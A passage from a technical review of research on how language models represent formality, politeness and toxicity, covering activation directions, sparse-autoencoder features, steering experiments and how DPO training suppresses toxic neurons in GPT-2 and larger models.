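where w is the word's vector and c and b are constants. In the full method, they gave the words from the five pairs artificial ratings beyond the ends of the human scale, and they also penalised directions that strayed from the word-pair direction d:

total error = α × rating error + (1 − α) × (1 − cosine of d and f)

A small α, which keeps f close to the word-pair direction, worked best. The table gives the percentage of word pairs in the right order, measured on words that the researchers had held out from the fitting:

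| Vectors | Word pairs only | Ratings only | Word pairs and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 73 | 53 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 64 | 52 | 69 |
| RoBERTa-large | 67 | 53 | 71 |

Ratings helped the two contextual models by 4 or 5 points but made GloVe worse, so the three ended up about equal. The method helped much more with properties of objects, such as the size of animals or the cost of clothes. For these properties, it added 27 points on average where the word pairs had done worst, but under 2 where they had done best. Formality pairs already worked reasonably well, which left less to gain. Erk and Apidianaki also tuned the method on object properties, not formality.

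Ratings alone did surprisingly badly. Erk and Apidianaki blame overfitting, but that seems unlikely to explain everything, because GloVe has only 300 coordinates and the fitting used about 1,000 rated words. The formula could be part of the problem. If c and b are unconstrained during training, shrinking f, c and b towards zero can make the rating error tiny without capturing anything about formality.

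The predicted ratings were much less accurate than the rankings. Adding human ratings cut the mean squared error from 60 to 1.6 for GloVe, and from over 200 to about 3 or less for the other two. But even the best direction did worse than predicting 0 for every word, which would give an error of about 1 because the researchers had rescaled the human ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These directions are therefore useful for predicting which of two words is more formal, but not how formal a word is.

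### Slang and literal uses of the same word

Kialy and colleagues compare slang uses of a word, such as *fire* in "That movie was straight fire", with literal uses of the same word. They collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian from subtitles, forums, song lyrics and social media. The English examples cover 130 words, but the Hebrew ones cover only 18 and the Russian ones 15.

They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the target word. Sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained split these activations into 131,072 features at each of two layers, 9 and 20. For each language and layer, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on slang:

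difference = share of slang uses with the feature active − share of literal uses with it active

One feature at layer 20, for instance, was active on 60% of the English slang tokens and 8% of the literal ones. The figures were 24% and 3% in Hebrew, and 29% and 1% in Russian.

The researchers then compared the top 100 features in each language. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 appeared in all three lists. About 30 more at each layer appeared in exactly two lists, and about 210 in only one. Most of the features that distinguish slang in Gemma are therefore specific to one language, though a small group is shared by all three.

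In their 10,000 shuffles of the slang and literal labels, the three lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than seven, so sharing nine or ten is very unlikely to be a coincidence (p < 0.0001).

It is less certain that all the shared features track register. Using the same words in the slang and literal examples removes vocabulary as a clue only if every word is slang equally often. Kialy and colleagues pooled all the words in a language before comparing slang with literal uses. If *fire* is usually slang in their data and other words are usually literal, a feature for fire will rank highly even if it doesn't track register. The word lists for all three languages include a word for fire, so such a feature could even end up in the shared core. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between each word and its usual sense. Comparing slang and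 literal uses separately for each word would rule it out.

Other evidence does support the register explanation. The researchers multiplied each shared feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which words the feature makes more likely. For about half of the features, the top words were clearly casual, such as *dudes*, *homie*, *vibes* and *swag*. The rest had no obvious theme.

The shared features also point in somewhat similar directions. At layer 20, their average cosine with each other was 0.15, compared with a typical size of 0.02 for their cosines with random features. But a cosine of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, so the ten features are only loosely aligned and don't all represent the same "slang direction".

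### Changing the model's register

Kialy and colleagues tested whether the shared features influence what Gemma writes. They averaged the directions of the ten layer-20 features and scaled the result to length one. They then added this vector to the activation at every token while the model completed 20 openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was". They used six strengths from −150 (more formal) to 100 (more casual). GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

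They did this in the three original languages and in six others that had played no part in finding the features. A negative correlation means that the text became less formal as the strength increased:

| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation between strength and formality |
|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.51 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 |
| German | no | −0.46 |
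| Japanese | no | −0.51 |
| Hindi | no | −0.43 |
| Thai | no | −0.50 |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 |
| Amharic | no | −0.44 |

The effect is moderate but consistent. A correlation of −0.5 means steering strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation in formality scores. Across the six new languages, the average score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most casual one, with most of the change on the casual side. About 90% of completions stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English.

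The completions also used local slang instead of translating English expressions. For the film prompt, Russian completions included *бомба* (literally "bomb", meaning "a blast"). For the opening "Yo, that party was", steering towards formality produced "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", while steering towards informality produced "LIT last night!"

As a control, the researchers steered with five sets of ten random features in English and German. The average correlation with formality was 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the shared features in the same test. The correlations for the shared features are further from zero here than in the table because this test used only three widely spaced steering strengths, one of them beyond the range in which the model's text stayed fluent. The control suggests that disturbing the model does not by itself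 explain the change in register.

The control with random features doesn't show that the formality features affect only register. Most of the 20 openings invite an opinion, and many of the casual completions are enthusiastic as well as informal. Steering with enthusiasm features would be a stricter control. Kialy and colleagues doubt that anyone could completely separate register from meaning and feeling.

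Another test suggests that information about register extends well beyond the ten features. The researchers steered each source language with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two languages but not for that one. The correlations at layer 20 were between −0.72 and −0.77, stronger than with the shared core. Some of these features still belong to the core, since a feature can miss a language's top 20 and be in its top 100.

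Steering was also stronger at layer 9 than at layer 20, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.64 in the three source languages, even though the layer-20 features form a tighter group. A layer with more tightly grouped formality features is therefore not necessarily a better place to steer. This resembles the gap between reading and steering that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment.

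### How reliable is the formality judge?

All the steering results depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. To check them, fluent speakers rated 30 completions in each of four languages, with one rater per language. The raters were the researchers themselves or people they knew. Overall, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, but the agreement varied a lot by language:

- 0.80 in German
- 0.77 in English
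- 0.47 in Hebrew
- 0.37 in Russian

Kialy and colleagues say this is within the range of disagreement between humans. That is fair for English, where two people's ratings correlated at 0.81, but less so for Hebrew, where they correlated at 0.62. They report no second rater for Russian, where 0.37 is below the 0.5 to 0.7 they cite from earlier work on formality.

Noise in the judge's ratings would normally weaken a correlation, so noise alone is unlikely to have created the effect in Russian. A systematic error would be more serious. The researchers warn, for example, that the judge's ratings might reflect Western ideas of formality in Thai or Amharic. Nobody checked the ratings in Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic, which provide most of the evidence that the effect carries over to new languages.

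The researchers list other limits. They tested one model, and only at layers with available sparse autoencoders. The features may form a hub centred on English, because even features that distinguish slang only in Hebrew or Russian often promote English words. Informal language also includes looser grammar as well as slang, and a study of single target words can't detect looser grammar directly.

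### Formality in current embedding models

Formality is still hard to isolate in more recent models. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 ways of turning a whole text into one vector on 96 datasets about style. Its register score combines seven datasets on formality, complexity, politeness and related qualities, and the paper doesn't report formality separately.

RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with no special training on style, had the highest register score, 42.5 out of 100. StyleDistance, which its developers trained to represent style, scored 40.0. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the best models for representing what a text is about, scored 33.9, lower than simple counts of things like syllables and parts of speech, which scored 38.6. The scores average several measures, so they are useful for comparing models but aren't percentages of correct answers.

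One of the formality datasets consists of messages in five increasingly formal versions, from "Lol your always so convincing" to "You are consistently persuasive". GPT-5 mini wrote the more formal versions. A model has to put one set of texts in the same stylistic order as another set. In a harder version of this task, the researchers add a distractor, a text that matches the topic of the reference texts but not their style. A model that relies on topic will tend to choose it.

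Across eleven datasets of this type, covering formality and other aspects of style, StyleDistance was right 44% of the time in the harder version and RoBERTa-base only 10%, although StyleDistance had the advantage of being trained on data that included two of the datasets. RoBERTa's vectors thus contain a good deal of information about style, but topic has a stronger influence on which texts are close together. Projecting the vectors onto a formality direction is one way to reduce that influence, because it removes any differences perpendicular to the direction.

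Models that write text from left to right had low register scores, between 32 and 36. This doesn't mean that they represent formality poorly, because Rivera Soto and colleagues took only the activation at the final token, which the model uses mainly to choose the next word. Kialy and colleagues found plenty of information about register in the middle layers of one such model, but almost no active features for their target words at layer 31. The choice of layer and token could easily matter more than the choice of model.

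### Do the results from words and from context agree?

The studies agree that models encode formality as more than word frequency. A direction derived from seven word pairs, none containing a full sentence, ranked new sentences by formality correctly up to 87% of the time. This is the best evidence that word pairs capture something general. Ranking the same sentences by word frequency did worse than chance.

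However, GloVe's 83% on those sentences shows that a method can do well without context. The slang study is better evidence that a model infers register from context, since the target word is the same on both sides of the comparison. Its steering results also show that information about register affects what the model writes, which the ranking tests could not show.

The two kinds of study may be measuring different parts of the scale. Pairs such as *test* / *verify* contrast ordinary words with formal ones, while the slang study contrasts ordinary uses with very casual ones. A model could represent "stiff and official" and "slangy" separately, so we might learn little about one from a direction for the other. Steering with the slang features made Gemma's text much more casual but only somewhat more formal, which fits this possibility.

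The models also differ. The contextual models in the word-pair studies have at most a few hundred million parameters and are not normally used to generate text, whereas Gemma has 9 billion parameters and generates text. A direct comparison would take fairly little work. Researchers could compute a direction from formality pairs in Gemma, measure its cosine with the slang direction at the same layer, and steer the model with each direction in turn.

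## Do models represent politeness apart from formality and toxicity?

In real text, politeness differs from formality and from the absence of toxicity, although the three are correlated. It is less clear whether language models represent them as separate directions. Published measurements of the angles between these directions are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from word statistics, classifiers and studies of related traits.

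### Which words make a request polite?

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, had crowd workers rate over 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request. After rescaling, the average request scored 0 and the standard deviation was 0.7. In the Wikipedia requests, small words and their position made a large difference:

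| Feature of the request | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
| *Please* in the middle | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| *Could* or *would* | "Could you …" | 0.47 |
| *Can* or *will* | "Can you …" | 0.09 |
| *Please* at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| *You* at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 |
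| Blunt opening | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

*Please* usually softens a question when it comes in the middle of a sentence, but at the start it usually introduces a command.

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, used these ratings to score individual tokens. For each token, they compared its odds of appearing in polite requests with its odds of appearing in the other requests:

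score = log(odds in polite requests) − log(odds in other requests)

They then divided the score by its approximate standard error, so that rare words could not get high scores by luck:

z = score ÷ √( 1/count in polite requests + 1/count in other requests )

They also smooth the counts slightly. Suppose the two sets of requests contain 50,000 tokens each. A word that occurs 300 times in the polite set and 100 times in the other has a score of about 1.1 and a z of about 9.5. A word that occurs three times in the polite set and once in the other has the same score, but its z is only about 0.95.

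The tokens with the highest z for polite requests include *Thanks* (11.9), *help* (10.3), *please* (8.7), *you* (8.2), *Would* (7.5) and *could* (7.3). For impolite requests they include *why* (10.1), the *'t* in words like *don't* (7.3), *not* (6.1) and capitalized *You* (5.1). *You* and *you* are separate tokens, so the table reflects a little about position in the sentence even though it scores one token at a time.

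Some of the scores reflect topic instead. *Map* is on the polite list, while *revert*, *remove* and *evidence* are on the impolite one, presumably because Wikipedia editors use them in disputes. The scores also apply only to requests. *Not* marks impolite requests, but in the feedback study by Zhao and Hawkins, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about a terrible performance tended to choose "wasn't terrible" over "was bad", as did the best-fitting open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

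Word pairs such as *sorry* / *shut-up* miss most of what makes a request polite or impolite. *Sorry* is only 19th on the polite list, and the top 50 impolite tokens include neither *shut* nor any swear word. Most rude requests on Wikipedia are curt or accusing rather than abusive. Isolated words also don't show that *please* can signal politeness or impoliteness depending on its position. A pair like "Could you please check this?" / "Please check this." would capture that while keeping the content the same.

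In this dataset of Wikipedia requests, individual words carry most of the information about politeness, and position and grammar add a little more. A classifier that only counted words separated the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter with 80% accuracy. Adding features such as those in the table raised this to 84%, and people reached 87%. Many of the informative words, though, are function words that few people would think to put in a politeness list.

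### Steering with the word scores

An and colleagues used their token scores to control what a model writes. Their method, SWAI, works on the model's final scores for the next token:

1. Take the 100 tokens that the model considers most likely.
2. Rank them by z for the target quality, such as politeness.
3. Add 1.5 to the model's scores for the top 50.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token as usual.

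The z-scores only determine which 50 tokens get the bonus. The bonus is the same for each of them and multiplies their odds against the other 50 by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The method chooses only among likely tokens, so it can replace *can* with *could* where both fit, but it can't insert *thanks* where the word would make no sense.

The researchers had two Llama models rewrite requests to be polite, neutral or impolite, and GPT-4o judged whether each rewrite had the intended quality. They compared SWAI with prompting and with two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, which rely on additional trained models. The table gives the percentage of rewrites with the intended quality:

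| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 56.7 | 49.5 |
| GeDi | 22.1 | 15.6 |
| DExperts | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| SWAI | 77.2 | 79.2 |

The choice of tokens matters. Shuffling the z-scores among tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 36 points, and using the impolite scores to make text polite, or the reverse, lowered it by about 50 points.

SWAI did less well on toxicity, where the task was to continue a text. When the target was toxic text, the judge found 38% of SWAI's continuations toxic, compared with 0.5% for prompting and 58% for DExperts.

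The politeness results are partly circular because GPT-4o's instructions listed greetings, gratitude, *could*, *would* and mid-sentence *please* as signs of politeness, and SWAI makes these same words more likely. A rewrite full of them might pass even if a person found it odd or insincere. Human raters checked the method only on reading level. Prompting was also a weak baseline, because neither Llama model was trained to follow instructions.

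SWAI never reads or changes the model's activations. It makes text seem polite to this judge using only a table of word statistics, so its success is not evidence for or against the model having a politeness direction. Likewise, if activation steering makes a model write *thanks* and *could* more often, the added direction might represent politeness or only those words.

### Being polite and writing about manners

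A feature that is active on the word *polite* doesn't necessarily track polite language. Neuronpedia, a website that displays features from inside language models, lists one from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with the automatic label "terms related to rudeness and politeness". The feature is active on both sides of the contrast:

| Word | Highest listed activation |
|---|---|
| *rude* | 32.6 |
| *polite* | 26.4 |
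| *disrespectful* | 15.0 |
| *respectful* | 14.8 |

It also makes *rude*, *etiquette*, *polite* and *manners* more likely as next words, so it seems to represent manners as a subject. One of the sentences that strongly activate it tells someone to stay polite or leave, which mentions politeness but isn't especially polite. *Thanks*, *please* and *could* don't appear among the listed examples.

Even the label "manners" fits this feature only loosely. Two of its four strongest examples are about a "rude awakening", which has little to do with manners. The feature is also more active on the first part of *rudder* (18.6) than on *disrespectful*, so it partly tracks spelling.

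Subtracting one side of a word pair from the other helps here. If a list contained *polite* / *rude*, this feature would be active on both words and would mostly cancel. It would not cancel if the researcher compared words about manners with unrelated neutral words. Someone who searches the labels for a politeness feature is even more likely to run into this problem, because an automatic label may describe either the subject or the style.

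A simple way to check whether a feature represents polite language or the topic of manners is to test it on sentences that have only one of the two. A feature for polite language should be active on "Could you possibly send me the file?", which is polite but doesn't mention manners, and inactive on "Rudeness is common in heavy traffic", which mentions manners but isn't polite.

### Politeness and formality

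The most direct comparison of politeness and formality comes from Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDIP*. They collected politeness ratings for 500 Wikipedia requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean and Hungarian. They fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa separately on English politeness ratings and English formality labels, and tested each resulting classifier on the other's task.

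**From politeness to formality.** The politeness classifier predicted formality correctly only 73–74% of the time in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, even after the researchers adjusted its threshold. Always answering "formal" would have been right 80% of the time, because the test data had four formal rewrites for every informal sentence. The classifier's output may still contain a little information about formality, since labelling a random 80% of the sentences formal would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

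**From formality to politeness.** Here guessing gives 50%. The formality classifier averaged about 60% across the nine languages, while the politeness classifier averaged 81%.

Srinivasan and Choi also gave the politeness classifier matched pairs of informal and formal sentences. It gave both versions the same label in 81% of the English pairs and 76–78% of the pairs in the other three languages. For example, it labelled both "why do they try to sound british ?" and "Why do they attempt to sound British?" impolite. This suggests that the classifier's labels depend in large part on what a sentence does, such as offering help or finding fault, which formal wording doesn't change.

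Formality still had some effect. The classifier gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite in 68% of the English pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. The shift was usually too small to change the label.

These labels come from a classifier, not from human judges. The classifier was also trained on requests, whereas the matched pairs come from Yahoo Answers and many are not requests. Still, the token scores from An and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their top 50 polite tokens include *Hi*, *Hey*, *ok*, *stuff* and two smiley faces, all casual. Polite Wikipedia editors seem to use both the friendly and the deferential kinds of politeness that Brown and Levinson described, and only the deferential kind is formal.

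The classifier results don't establish how a model represents the two qualities before it is trained to classify them. This training changes the model's activations, so it can create a distinction that was weak or absent beforehand.

### Politeness and toxicity

An and colleagues also computed token scores for RealToxicityPrompts. Swear words, sexual words and insults make up much of the toxic list, but *you* has the highest score (39.7), and *I*, *your* and *me* score only slightly below many of the swear words. The list also includes *black*, *woman* and *women*, so it partly reflects whom toxic texts are about. The non-toxic list includes *the*, *government*, *million*, *officials* and *percent*, which suggest news reports.

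Comparing toxic with non-toxic text therefore also compares personal talk with official prose, so a toxicity direction derived from such data would likely include some informality.

The tokens *you*, *I*, *your*, *me* and *like* are among the top 50 for both toxic text and polite requests, but none of the swear words or insults on the toxic list is among the top 50 for impolite requests. This is partly because the texts come from different sources, and Wikipedia editors probably swear at each other less than people do elsewhere online. Still, the comparison shows that a list for toxicity and a list for impoliteness can have very little in common.

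The two hardest cases are hateful statements in civil wording and friendly vulgarity. A scorer that only added up these token scores would count several words as non-toxic in a hateful claim that begins "According to government officials". It would rate "You're a damn genius and I love you" as toxic because of *you*, *damn* and *I*. Real detectors use the whole sentence and can do better, but Perspective has still missed civilly worded hate and flagged friendly vulgarity.

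The ToxiGen and Implicit Hate datasets cover the first case. Both focus on indirect hateful statements, mostly without slurs or swear words. A toxicity direction based on pairs like *idiot* / *friend* might well miss such statements. Testing the direction on these datasets, and separately on friendly swearing, would show whether it represents hostility or just certain words.

Sentiment is the most obvious thing that rudeness and toxicity share. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, used a classifier to predict many stylistic qualities for a million tweets and then measured how they go together:

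| | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Impoliteness also tended to occur with offensive language. The researchers generated text with each combination of politeness and sentiment, and human judges found the mismatched combinations, such as positive and impolite, less successful.

One classifier made all the predictions, so some of the correlation could come from the classifier confusing the qualities. Kang and Hovy report similar tendencies in 500 texts that people had labelled, but the sample was too small for reliable statistics. If the correlations are real, a model trained on such text could predict it better by linking politeness with sentiment.

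### Evidence from inside models

The closest evidence about directions comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied impoliteness, evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and humor in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training snapshots. For each trait, they had the model write text showing the trait and text showing its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations for the two.

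They did this at 17 points during training and plotted all the directions on a two-dimensional map. The directions for *impolite* and *evil* moved in parallel, which they suggest may mean the two traits are intertwined. This is weak evidence, because a two-dimensional map distorts distances between vectors with thousands of coordinates. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the traits separated more cleanly.

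Later training on example answers made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, but not towards evil. Steering towards evil became harder only in the next stage, when the model learned from preferences between answers. So even if the two directions are related, training can weaken one without weakening the other. However, *evil* here means actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, which is quite different from using toxic language.

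*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tone can vary separately from sentiment. The researchers used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events in several tones, including formal and casual. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activations for each negative version from those for the matching positive one and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

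When the researchers removed this direction, 83–91% of the length of a typical difference remained. The remainder still predicted tone, with accuracy 11 to 36 points above a strict baseline from shuffled labels. They then steered Llama with the tone component alone. In blind comparisons, the steered text matched the target tone better 93% of the time and kept the intended sentiment 99% of the time.

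This suggests that formality and sentiment are at least partly separate in Llama. Politeness was not among the tones studied, but the same design would help show whether a politeness direction contains anything beyond positive sentiment.

Some evidence also comes from single neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) identified neurons in Llama 3 8B that were highly active on one style but not its opposite. When the model was rewriting impolite text to be polite, turning off its "polite" neurons reduced its success rate from 79.5% to 65.5%. When it was rewriting formal text to be informal, turning off its "informal" neurons caused a smaller drop, from 11.2% to 8.5%.

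Lai and colleagues compared polite neurons with impolite ones and formal neurons with informal ones. Comparing the polite neurons with the formal ones would be a better test of whether models represent politeness and formality separately, and turning off the formal neurons during a politeness task would be even better.

### How to measure the separation

The cosine between a politeness direction and a formality direction is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the model's other directions are. In *GEMS* (2026), directions for different styles and kinds of moral reasoning had an average cosine of about 0.8 with one another. In a model where that is typical, a cosine of 0.8 between politeness and formality would not indicate a special link between them.

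A moderate cosine might also reflect an association between two traits rather than a failure to distinguish them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between directions for *calm* and *dependable*, and attributes it to stereotypes in the training text. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the geometry of features closely matches the associations people report in surveys. Most people associate politeness with formality, so a model could represent the two as distinct and still have a positive cosine between their directions.

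A fair test would start with requests in all four combinations of the two qualities (these examples are invented):

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Would you be so kind as to move your vehicle?" | "Remove your vehicle. Your incompetence is remarkable." |
| Casual | "Hey, could you move your car? Thanks!" | "Move your car, dummy." |

With the average activation for each cell, the two directions are

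politeness = ½ × [ (formal polite − formal rude) + (casual polite − casual rude) ]

formality = ½ × [ (formal polite − casual polite) + (formal rude − casual rude) ]

This balance avoids the problem with lists that share a side, where unrelated words can produce a cosine of 0.5. If the four cell averages were unrelated and equally long, the cosine here would be 0, because two would raise it and the other two would lower it by the same amount. It would still be safer to use different requests for the two directions, so that no text contributes to both.

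Toxicity can be added as a third quality by including hateful requests in polite wording and rude requests that aren't hateful, such as "You need to fix this".

The next step is to find out what counts as a high or low cosine in that model. Shuffling the labels shows what chance would produce, and directions for unrelated qualities, such as tense, show what is normal. The researcher also needs an upper limit. Two politeness directions from separate sets of requests won't match perfectly, because each contains noise. If they have a cosine of r₁ with each other, and two formality directions have a cosine of r₂, then

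corrected cosine = measured cosine ÷ √(r₁ × r₂)

For example, if r₁ and r₂ are both 0.6, a measured cosine of 0.3 between politeness and formality becomes 0.5. Without this correction, noisy directions would look more separate than they are. The formula assumes that the noise in the different sets is independent.

Cross-prediction is a useful second test because it doesn't depend on angles. The researcher uses each direction to predict human ratings of every quality, on texts that weren't used to find that direction. *Aff2Vec* (2018) provides about 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, rated for both formality and politeness. Each direction should predict its own quality best. The politeness direction should also predict politeness with some accuracy among emails with the same formality rating. Otherwise, it is probably a formality direction.

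The last test is to steer with each direction and measure all three qualities in the output. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) points out that when two directions are nearly parallel, steering along one also moves the activation along the other. The paper addresses this by transforming the space to make the directions perpendicular. That may be useful for control, but only the angle before the transformation is evidence about the model, because the transformation sets the angle afterwards.

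## Where in a model is toxicity represented?

Researchers have not found a single place in a model that represents toxicity. Simple probes can distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, and some vectors in a model's weights clearly promote insults and swear words. But the layers most associated with toxicity differ between models and between methods, and the most obviously toxic neurons explain only a small part of how safety training works. Nearly all of this evidence comes from labelled comments and sentences. Only one of the studies below builds a toxicity vector from word lists, with five words in each list.

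### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The feed-forward part adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the token's activation:

update = m₁ × v₁ + m₂ × v₂ + … + mₙ × vₙ

The *value vectors* v₁ to vₙ are model parameters, so they are the same for every text. The weights m₁ to mₙ depend on the text, because the model computes each one from the dot product of the current activation with another fixed vector, the *key*. A key and its value vector make up one neuron. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding shows which words the neuron makes more likely when it is active.

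In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this to look for toxicity in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, using the model's last-layer activations averaged over each comment. The probe was right 94% of the time.

Most comments in such data are harmless, so a probe can score high accuracy without detecting toxicity well. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a similar probe on a multilingual model and also got 94%. In their version of the data, always answering "non-toxic" would be right 90% of the time. A fairer measure is how often the probe ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, which it did 86% of the time.

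Lee and colleagues then searched GPT-2's weights for the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe, and kept 128. The words that these vectors promote fall into recognisable groups:

- *delusional*, *hypocritical*, *arrogant* (layer 12)
- *disgrace*, *shameful*, *coward* (layer 16)
- *whining*, *idiots*, *stupid*, *smug* (layer 18)
- swear words, *garbage*, *trash* (layer 19)
- sexual terms (also layer 19)

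When the 128 vectors were split into principal directions, the first direction promoted mainly insults and swear words. The next two promoted sexual words, which in one of the two were mostly about women. So even this small model can separately represent several things that the label "toxic" covers.

Subtracting the vectors from GPT-2's activations tests whether they affect its output. The test used the "challenge" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, which has 1,199 openings that lead to extremely toxic text. Without any subtraction, GPT-2's completions had an average toxicity of 0.453, as scored by the Perspective API. Subtracting a single value vector from the last activation lowered this to 0.305, and subtracting the probe lowered it to 0.245, with only slightly worse predictions of ordinary text. For the opening "You are such a piece of", the most likely next word changed from a swear word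 to *work*.

### Preference training leaves the vectors in place

Lee and colleagues next trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety method that trains on pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely relative to the other. They used 24,576 pairs, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. Average toxicity fell to 0.208.

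The toxic value vectors were still there after DPO, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny weight changes had together shifted the activations away from the keys of the toxic neurons, so these neurons became less active. To confirm this, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised toxicity to 0.458, about where it had been before training.

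Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found similar evidence in a small experiment on a newer model, Gemma-3-1B. They fine-tuned it with DPO and then trained new probes on its activations. The new probes ranked toxic replies above harmless ones 77% of the time when a text classifier had chosen the preferred replies for DPO, and 93–99% of the time when probes had chosen them. Toxicity could therefore still be read from the activations after fine-tuning, though each result comes from a single run. Probes trained on different comments also pointed in quite different directions. Each probe was trained on only 500 examples, so some of this difference is probably noise, but it is a reason not to treat any one probe as *the* toxicity direction.

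### A few neurons or most of them?

The 2024 account suggests that toxicity sits in a small number of neurons, which DPO keeps quiet. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They took the original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to the values that these neurons have after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives the average toxicity of completions on the same 1,199 openings, as scored by the classifier Detoxify:

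| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| All four groups changed | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and about 3% in the other two models.

The rest of the effect comes from small changes across the whole network. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its value vector, so it can reduce toxicity in several ways. For example, if the value vector extends 2 units along the toxic direction and the activation is −0.1, the neuron contributes −0.2. Lowering the activation to −0.15 makes the contribution −0.3. Yang and colleagues therefore sort neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity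 and whether the activation is positive or negative. Changing all four groups reproduces or nearly reproduces DPO's effect.

The four groups are broader than they sound, because together they include every neuron that DPO moved away from toxicity, which is 52–58% of all feed-forward neurons. The others moved slightly towards it. The finding is therefore that DPO's effect is spread widely across the network.

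Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Projecting Out the Malice* when they removed neurons instead of copying DPO's changes. Switching off the 500 most toxic neurons lowered average toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They argue that combinations of the remaining vectors can reproduce the toxic ones. For example, several vectors in Qwen3 that promote harmless words point away from swear words, so a negative activation on one of them makes swearing more likely.

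Lee and colleagues reduced toxicity in GPT-2 by a third by subtracting one vector from every token's final activation. They chose the strength of the subtraction and applied it whether or not the corresponding neuron was active. This shows that subtracting the vector can suppress toxic words, but not that the neuron normally produces them.

Yang and colleagues also provide the most direct word-level evidence on toxicity. They averaged the embeddings of five toxic words (*damn*, *asshole* and three other swear words) and subtracted the average for *hello*, *thanks*, *friend*, *peace* and *welcome*. They used the resulting direction instead of the probe to decide which neurons to turn slightly up or down. With one setting, toxicity fell to between 0.16 and 0.26 in the four models, close to DPO's results, though the probe did better with the same setting. Ten words were enough to find a useful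 direction, but the two lists also differ in sentiment, as most toxicity pairs do.

### Toxic vectors across languages

If toxic vectors only encoded particular English words, training on English should do little for other languages. Li, Yong and Bach tested this with the same 24,576 English pairs. They trained several multilingual models and measured toxicity in 17 languages, with about 1,000 openings that translators had adapted from RealToxicityPrompts or written to reflect local culture. For each opening they generated 25 continuations and checked whether at least one was toxic:

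| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The effect was weaker in the larger models, probably because the researchers trained only a small share of those models' weights.

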